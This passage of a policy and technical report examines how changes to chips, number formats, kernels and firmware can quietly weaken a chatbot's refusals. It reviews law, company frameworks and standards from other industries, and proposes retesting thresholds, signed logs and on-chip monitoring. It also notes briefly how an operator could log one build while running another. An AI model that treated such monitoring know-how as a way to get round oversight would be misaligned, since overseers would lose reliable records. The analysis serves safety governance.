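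This duty depends on what the developer knows. If it tests the 4-bit build and finds that refusals have dropped, it has to revise its report, but if it never tests the build, it may have no grounds to think anything is wrong. The Code also requires continuing monitoring and regular updates for a developer's most capable models, so the developer might discover the drop later, but by then customers could have been using the build for months.

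### Substantially modified models in American state law

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations used for fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one.

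SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to need a report. One developer could include every new number format, while another could include only further training, so the same change could require a report from one company but not the other.

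A published definition has some force because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for not following its own framework. But a company has a reason to write a narrow definition if it expects to change chips often. A rise in harmful answers after a chip change would also not automatically count as an incident that the developer must report to the state, because the law limits reportable incidents to much more serious events, such as a loss of control that causes injury or death.

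New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, and it leaves much the same uncertainty about a model whose weights have been rounded but not retrained. Either state could easily say in guidance whether a change of number format counts. Covering kernels would be harder because they change so often.

### What makes AI companies test again

The companies' own safety frameworks govern many cases that the law leaves open. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability that existing safeguards don't already cover. Its examples include smaller updates that make a model unexpectedly more capable, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model, if its earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply as a result.

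Moving to a new chip at lower precision might be a change of that second kind, but OpenAI's own examples, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model, are quite different. The best argument for including the move is that a safeguards report may rely on refusals measured on the old build. Adding number formats to the examples in the rewritten framework could settle the question.

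The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework calls for another risk assessment if a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. A 4-bit build would normally perform slightly worse than the original. Anthropic's policy used to require a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computation with better training methods) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. Since February 2026, the policy has instead relied on regular Risk Reports. A 4-bit build of an already assessed model might appear in the next report, but there is no obvious reason the conversion alone would lead to new tests.

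These triggers make sense if the main danger is that a model becomes more capable, but they fit quantisation poorly because it can weaken refusals without increasing capability. A company could follow its framework exactly and never run a safety test on the build its customers use.

A faster chip could also affect capability indirectly. If it halves the cost of each token, a user can buy twice as many attempts at a difficult task for the same money. A model with a 10% chance of solving the task on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and an 88% chance in twenty. The Code of Practice gives an increase in the computation available at the time of use as an example of a change that can require a new report. The change of chip might therefore deserve attention even if the model's answers stayed the same.

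### Aircraft

Aviation authorities accept DO-254 as the standard for complex custom chips in aircraft. It dates from 2000, and the European version, ED-80, has the same content. A designer assigns a chip a level from A to E according to what could happen if it failed, with A for failures that could destroy the aircraft. The level determines how thoroughly the designer must verify the chip. If a company modifies a chip or uses an existing one for a new purpose, it must analyse the effects and repeat any verification that no longer holds.

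DO-178C, the companion standard for software, addresses the test question almost directly. If a new compiler or compiler setting produces different machine instructions, tests of the old instructions may no longer be valid. If the processor changes, the company must repeat the tests of how the software and hardware work together. The equipment is also part of the aircraft's approved design, so the change needs approval from the aviation authority or an organisation it has authorised. The answer to all three questions is yes, although a minor change needs a much simpler approval than a major one.

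Neither standard was written for machine learning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore published separate guidance, with a second version in 2024. The guidance distinguishes the trained model from the inference model, which is the version converted to run on the aircraft's hardware. A company must show that the properties it verified in the trained model still hold after conversion and optimisation. It must also identify how the training hardware differs from the aircraft's and assess whether the differences could affect the model's behaviour.

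This is very close to what an overseer of chatbots would want. But EASA's guidance isn't binding, and it covers systems that assist or work alongside people, not fully autonomous ones. SAE and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard on machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The joint standard also treats implementing a model on its target hardware as a separate step, where the company must check that the model still does what its designers specified.

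The approach would be harder to apply to a chatbot because it requires a list of properties to preserve. The designer of a runway detector can require it to find the runway's edges to within a metre, then run the same 10,000 images through both builds. A chat model's developer would first have to decide which behaviours matter. It might promise, for instance, that the refusal rate on a set of prompts won't fall by more than one percentage point, but that wouldn't cover harmful requests that nobody had thought to include.

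### Medical devices

In the United States, many moderate-risk medical devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a new submission for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". This test applies to both hardware and software, so it is the same whether a number format counts as one or the other.

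The manufacturer makes the first decision about whether a change is significant, and must record its reasons if it doesn't make a submission. Either way, quality rules require the manufacturer to review the change, and to verify and validate it as appropriate before release. The manufacturer of a program that looks for bleeding on brain scans would probably struggle to justify switching to 4-bit weights without rerunning the test scans. Retesting is therefore the clearest of the three answers, while the need for approval depends on what the tests and the manufacturer's risk analysis show.

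Since late 2022, American law has also let manufacturers get approval for some changes in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass, and the risks and benefits. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

Suppose the plan for the brain-scan program allows a move to a certain chip at 8-bit precision if the program still finds at least 95% of bleeds in 2,000 scans. Under the plan, the manufacturer can release a new build that finds 96% but not one that finds 93%. The FDA's guidance on AI devices is mostly about retraining, so using a plan for a new chip is an interpretation, but the method seems well suited to it.

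The EU AI Act's pre-determined changes work in a similar way, except that the provider of a hiring system would write and assess the plan alone, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can rely on it. The EU's guidance on medical devices gives examples of significant and insignificant software changes and a flowchart for telling them apart. CERRE recommends drawing on this experience for the AI Act. A few examples about chips and number formats would remove much of the uncertainty described above.

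### Cars

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronics in cars. It is voluntary, and it doesn't require a company to get a regulator's permission before changing a chip. A company that follows it must analyse the effects of the change and repeat the affected work. If engineers tested software on something other than the car's own hardware, they must also analyse the differences between the test setup and that hardware, and use them to plan further tests on the real hardware. In the test case, results from a data-centre GPU wouldn't be enough for a model that will run on a chip in the car.

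The 2018 edition added a part with guidance on applying the standard to semiconductors, including how to estimate the rate of random hardware faults and how to detect them. For the most safety-critical functions, the standard's usual target is fewer than 10 dangerous failures per billion hours.

The figures for silent data corruption given earlier show how demanding this target is. If one accelerator in 1,000 is defective and produces a wrong result every 1,100 hours, the average across all accelerators is about 900 wrong results per billion hours, or 90 times the target. The comparison is rough, because the target counts only failures that could make the car dangerous, and many wrong results would be harmless. Car chips often reach such targets by running a calculation on two processor cores at once and comparing the results.

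## Proposals for governing changes below the software

No complete scheme for governing changes to the layers below the software seems to exist. Researchers have proposed parts of one, mostly to make experiments repeatable or to enforce export controls, and other industries have practices that a regulator could adapt. The cost estimates below are rough and assume a price of $30,000 per accelerator.

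| Measure | Who would run it | Main cost | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the chip, number format and engine with every safety test | Whoever runs the test | A few hours per test | Published for research, extended here to safety tests |
| Retest when builds measurably differ | Developer or operator | Labelling thousands of answers | Published as a research method, its use as a trigger is an inference |
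| Keep a reference build | Developer | An eight-chip server, about $240,000 | Published for research, extended here |
| Sign logs of firmware and compiler versions | Operator | Engineers' time | Published for verifying training, extended here |
| Record and independently check AI-written circuits | Chip designer and an outside team | A second set of design tools and several weeks | Inference |
| Store sample chips | Chip designer or an outside laboratory | About $600,000 for 20 chips per revision | Inference |
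| Require counters and readable activations | Chip designer and engine's maintainers | Chip area and some speed | Counters published, activations an inference |

### Reporting what ran the test

Pape and colleagues propose that what testers report should depend on how much of the system they control. A tester running a model on their own machine would name the engine and its version, the exact weights file, the number format, the hardware, and the settings for prompts, decoding and optimisation. A customer of an API can't know most of this, so they would give the provider, the model's exact name, the date, and any system fingerprint sent with the answers. Testers would also publish the result for each prompt so that others could make paired comparisons between builds.

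A useful report would identify the attention kernels as well as the engine, or give a hash of the whole build. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only the attention kernels within one engine altered the generated text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, could amend its draft guidelines to require testers to report the chip and number format used. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that safety evaluations should cover the products people actually use, and warns that the draft may rely too much on API access.

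A developer might object that its number format is a trade secret, because competitors could use it to estimate the cost of each answer. The developer could give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish only the build's hash. The public could then tell that the build had changed, but not whether the change mattered.

### Choosing a threshold

Requalification means repeating safety tests on a system after a change, before it returns to use. Running every test after every change would be impractical for kernels, which can change weekly. A short comparison with the old build could be used to determine when the full tests are necessary, provided that harmless numerical noise doesn't trigger the full tests.

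A threshold based on churn would fail in this way. A 2% limit would have required retesting all three of Kaya's 8-bit builds after the forced-start test, although none had shifted significantly. A threshold of one point on the measured shift isn't much better, because with churn of 10% and 562 prompts, the measured shift would exceed it by chance alone almost half the time.

Requiring a statistically significant change would deal with the noise but reward companies for testing badly, since a test with 50 prompts will rarely find anything significant. An equivalence test avoids this. The company chooses a margin in advance, and a build passes only if the whole 90% interval for its shift lies inside the margin. A small test gives a wide interval, so the company has a reason to use more prompts. If the true shift is zero, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is about

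n = 8.6 × churn / margin²

Kaya used a margin of five percentage points. With churn of 10%, a test with that margin needs about 340 prompts, while a margin of one point needs 8,600. Five points is too loose for a model that complies with 2% of harmful requests, because compliance could triple to 6% and still be within the margin.

The result of an equivalence test depends on the labels as much as on the margin. Kaya found 4-bit Llama equivalent to the original in the forced start when an automatic judge labelled the answers. With hand labels, the interval ran from about −9 to +11 points, too wide to pass. Human annotators also disagree with one another. Two of them labelled the same 100 answers in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), and their agreement score was only 0.38, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

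That study also gives a reason not to exempt 8-bit builds automatically. One 1.7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate, measured with a standard classifier, was 12.3 percentage points higher at 8 bits.

Even a well-designed trigger will sometimes stop a harmless build. If each harmless build has an 80% chance of passing, a company that checks 20 of them a year should expect four to fail. It could then run one larger test, on fresh prompts, for each build that fails. Unlimited retries would be a mistake, because a bad build would eventually pass by luck.

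### Keeping the old build

To make these comparisons, the developer has to keep the weights, engine, compiler settings and prompts from the original safety tests, and a machine that can run them. Pape and colleagues similarly suggest that leaderboards test models on both a reference implementation and a fast engine and publish the difference. They also ask engine developers for a slower mode that always gives the same output for the same input.

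Old machines wear out, and chip designers eventually stop supporting them. A developer can save the old build's answers to existing prompts, but not to future ones. A reference that runs on many kinds of chip would last longer. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) presents HEAL, a system meant to give the same task results on different hardware, and compares its output with that of an Nvidia H100 running in FP32. At a given precision, the accumulated numerical error was about the same on two Nvidia GPUs and AMD's MI300X.

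Whole-number arithmetic can be repeated exactly because adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits in the number format. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical logits from a language model on ARM and x86 processors, which use different instruction sets. In an image task, the whole-number version's logits differed from a floating-point version's by up to 0.049, but both versions selected the same pixels. A whole-number version of a chat model would still be a new build with its own rounding errors, so it would need safety tests before anyone used it as a reference.

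A reference build may have faults of its own, but it only has to reveal differences from the build that the safety testers examined.

### Signed logs

An operator could record the firmware, driver, compiler, engine and kernels on each machine, adding an entry whenever one of them changes. To make the log hard to falsify, each entry would include a hash of everything before it:

hₜ = H(entryₜ, hₜ₋₁)

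Altering or deleting an old entry would change every later hash. The operator could sign the latest hash and send it to an auditor each week without revealing the log.

Existing tools do part of this. *Caleta* (2026) describes software for running models locally that refuses to start if a file is missing or has the wrong hash. But its records of what it ran are unsigned, so they wouldn't convince someone who distrusts the operator. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a stronger approach from the company EQTY Lab. Keys inside the processor and GPU sign both a record of the software loaded at the start and a temporary key, which then signs any code or data loaded later. EQTY Lab designed this to show how a developer trained a model, but an operator could use the same kind of record for a model in service.

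Recording every kernel as it runs would produce far more data than a log of versions. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 of them.

Operators have a good reason to keep even this log private, because attackers could use a list of firmware versions to choose which known weaknesses to try. Petrie and Aarne suggest storing detailed logs locally and opening them only after an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or giving regulators access after a delay. An operator could log one build and run another. Hardware keys make that harder, and recomputing a sample of answers would be a separate check.

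### Checking circuits written by AI

For each circuit that an AI system writes or changes, the designer could record the model used, the specification it received, the hashes of the old and new RTL, the checks the circuit passed, and any inputs the engineers excluded from the proof. The record would also give a reason for every feature the model removed, such as the performance counters in OpenAI's processor test.

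A second team would then write its own tests from the specification and repeat the equivalence checks with another company's tools. If this took four weeks, it would add about a tenth to a nine-month schedule like Jalapeño's, unless the team worked alongside the designers. The RTL could stay on the designer's premises, and the team would publish only a signed statement of which version it had checked.

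Designers could fairly reply that a faulty multiplier is equally dangerous whoever wrote it, so the independent check should also apply to important circuits written by people. Recording the author still helps after someone finds a fault, because engineers can look for the same mistake in other circuits the same model wrote.

### Storing sample chips

Chip designers could keep samples from each batch in case a problem appears later, as drug manufacturers do. Petrie and Aarne make the closest proposal, which is to compare the open design of a security processor with scans of randomly selected chips.

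If an accelerator starts giving different answers after a year in service, an engineer could run the same build and firmware on an unused chip from storage. Different results would suggest that the chip in service has aged or developed a fault. Comparing samples from different batches could also reveal a revision that the designer hadn't announced. An outsider should choose the samples, since the designer could otherwise supply only its best chips.

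A sample of 20 chips has only about a 2% chance of including one with a defect that affects one chip in 1,000, so operators would have to keep testing the chips in service.

### Counters and readable activations

Petrie and Aarne list five things an overseer could measure on an accelerator: the contents of its memory, the kernels sent to it, its traffic with other chips, its performance counters and its power use. Combining several measurements makes cheating harder, because someone would have to falsify them all consistently. They are meant to verify what kind of computing a chip is doing, but a record of its kernels would also show whether a kernel had been replaced.

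A regulator could go further and require the engine to expose activations at certain layers if a safety monitor depends on them. That access might also let a thief reconstruct a customer's conversation. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which protects customers' data, blocks other devices from reading the accelerator's memory directly. The operator could avoid this conflict by running the monitor inside the protected system and exporting only its score.

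Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase of 1% to 2% would usually be acceptable for their own proposal, or 5% if regulations required it. Counters alone should cost much less than that, so requiring them seems easier to justify than requiring access to activations.

### Moving a model to a new accelerator

The following case uses invented figures. A company runs a chatbot in BF16 on Nvidia GPUs and wants to move it to another maker's accelerator with 4-bit weights. It could proceed like this:

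1. **Notice.** The company tells its safety team and any outside assessor which chip, number format, engine and firmware it plans to use. It chooses the test prompts and a margin of half a point before seeing any results.
2. **Reference.** It saves the old build and runs 9,000 harmful prompts through it. The model complies with 180 of them, or 2%.
3. **Noise.** It runs the old build again with a different batch size, to see how much the labels change when nothing important has changed.
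4. **Separate the causes.** It rounds the weights to four bits, expands them back to BF16 and runs them on the old GPU, as Kaya did. This shows the effect of rounding without the new chip. The company then tests the real 4-bit build on the new accelerator.

| Build | Newly complied | Newly refused | Shift (points) | 90% interval | Within margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old GPU, different batch size | 60 | 55 | +0.06 | −0.14 to +0.25 | Yes |
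| Old GPU, rounded weights | 150 | 60 | +1.00 | +0.74 to +1.26 | No |
| New accelerator, 4-bit | 155 | 62 | +1.03 | +0.76 to +1.30 | No |
| New accelerator, 8-bit | 75 | 66 | +0.10 | −0.12 to +0.32 | Yes |

The two 4-bit builds shifted by almost the same amount, so rounding probably caused most of the increase, and a better kernel wouldn't fix it. The company tries 8-bit weights instead, giving up some speed, and the new build passes. Because the company chose this build after another had failed, it repeats the comparison on fresh prompts. It then runs its full safety tests, recalibrates any monitors that read activations, and checks the new chips for faulty arithmetic.

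The company first sends 1% of its traffic to the new accelerators. It keeps the old servers ready for a month and asks the chip designer not to block the tested firmware during that time. After the full release, it logs each new kernel and runs the short comparison again.

If each answer has 500 tokens, the five builds, including the reference, produce about 22 million tokens, which would cost around $225 at $10 per million. To check the labels, someone would have to read both answers to each of the 683 prompts in the table whose labels changed, which would take about 45 hours at two minutes per answer.

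### The burden on small firms

A large developer would hardly notice 45 hours of work, but a firm with three employees would, especially if it had to repeat it after every update. Model developers, chip designers or engine maintainers could test common builds once and publish the results with a hash of each build. A small firm could rely on those results if it ran exactly the same build. They wouldn't apply to similar builds, since two 4-bit versions of the same model can behave quite differently.

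Regulators could also exempt services with few users. An exemption based only on the number of users would be risky in medicine or recruitment, where even a small service can do serious harm, so it should also depend on what the service is used for. Existing laws on high-risk systems already take use into account.

### What controls built into chips could verify

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features of a chip that help someone verify or restrict its use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, introduced the idea as "on-chip governance" and proposed a security module for every data-centre AI chip. The module would let users prove claims about their work, such as how much computing a training run had used, without handing over private data. It could also require an operating licence, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically.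 Without a valid key, the chip would stop working. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four uses for these mechanisms: verifying training and inference, verifying how many chips work together, reporting a chip's location, and licensing. Petrie and Aarne's design has a small processor to monitor the accelerator and a sealed enclosure to prevent tampering. In one application, the processors would add up the operations of every chip that contributed to a result, so that a developer couldn't disguise a large training run as several small ones.

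The technology for some of these uses is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that most of the feasible ones offer monitoring or administrative enforcement. On-chip metering of computation and hardware off-switches are still in research. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in mechanisms would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

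These mechanisms wouldn't by themselves reveal a change in a model's behaviour. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion operations per token. If an operator rounds the weights to four bits and a kernel expands them again before multiplying, the matrix multiplications still need the same number of operations, in the same building, even if the model now refuses far fewer harmful requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly assigns the computing to hardware verification and the model's behaviour to software safeguards.

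Recomputing a random sample of a chip's results would catch some faults. Petrie and Aarne would like their processor to be able to check the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it rechecked a random 1/192 of all results, it would have a 95% chance of finding a faulty circuit once the circuit had produced about 575 wrong results. The check would not detect a quantised build, because the chip correctly performs the operations that the kernel specifies.

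The mechanisms also change the lower layers, so they need auditing too. CNAS suggests starting with firmware updates for exported chips, and its module would eventually stop a chip from running without up-to-date firmware. Like anti-rollback, this could force an operator to abandon the firmware on which a model passed its tests. Regulators could reduce this problem by giving operators time to retest before an update becomes compulsory, except when attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the old version.

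### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act aims to stop smugglers from diverting AI chips to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass, as it has every year for half a century.

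The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department a year to act. It accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a smuggler could move chips before a scheduled visit and recommends random inspections. According to ZDNet Korea, the committee's version did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off.

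One option is for a chip to answer signals from a server at a known location. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the server gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could do it. Nvidia didn't confirm his account. According to Eastland, Nvidia has since announced that some foreign cloud companies must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that the requirements are infeasible.

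Industry executives also argue that tracking would discourage foreign buyers and help Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. That risk is more plausible because some customers may not want an American company to know where their chips are.

Nvidia objects to built-in controls more generally on security grounds. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches and backdoors would give attackers a single weakness to exploit. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, and the company denied that its chips had backdoors.

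Reber's argument is strongest against operating licences, since anyone who stole the licensing key or blocked renewals might be able to shut down thousands of chips. It is weaker against a chip that only reports its location. CNAS replies that on-chip governance needs neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors, but a foreign buyer who can't inspect the firmware can't confirm this.

To address that concern, Petrie and Aarne propose making the security processor's design open source and requiring several named parties to approve any update. They also suggest using processors from three manufacturers and acting on the majority result when their outputs differ. A Chinese buyer could ask for one of the three to come from a Chinese factory, though the accelerator beside them would still contain Nvidia's closed circuits and firmware.
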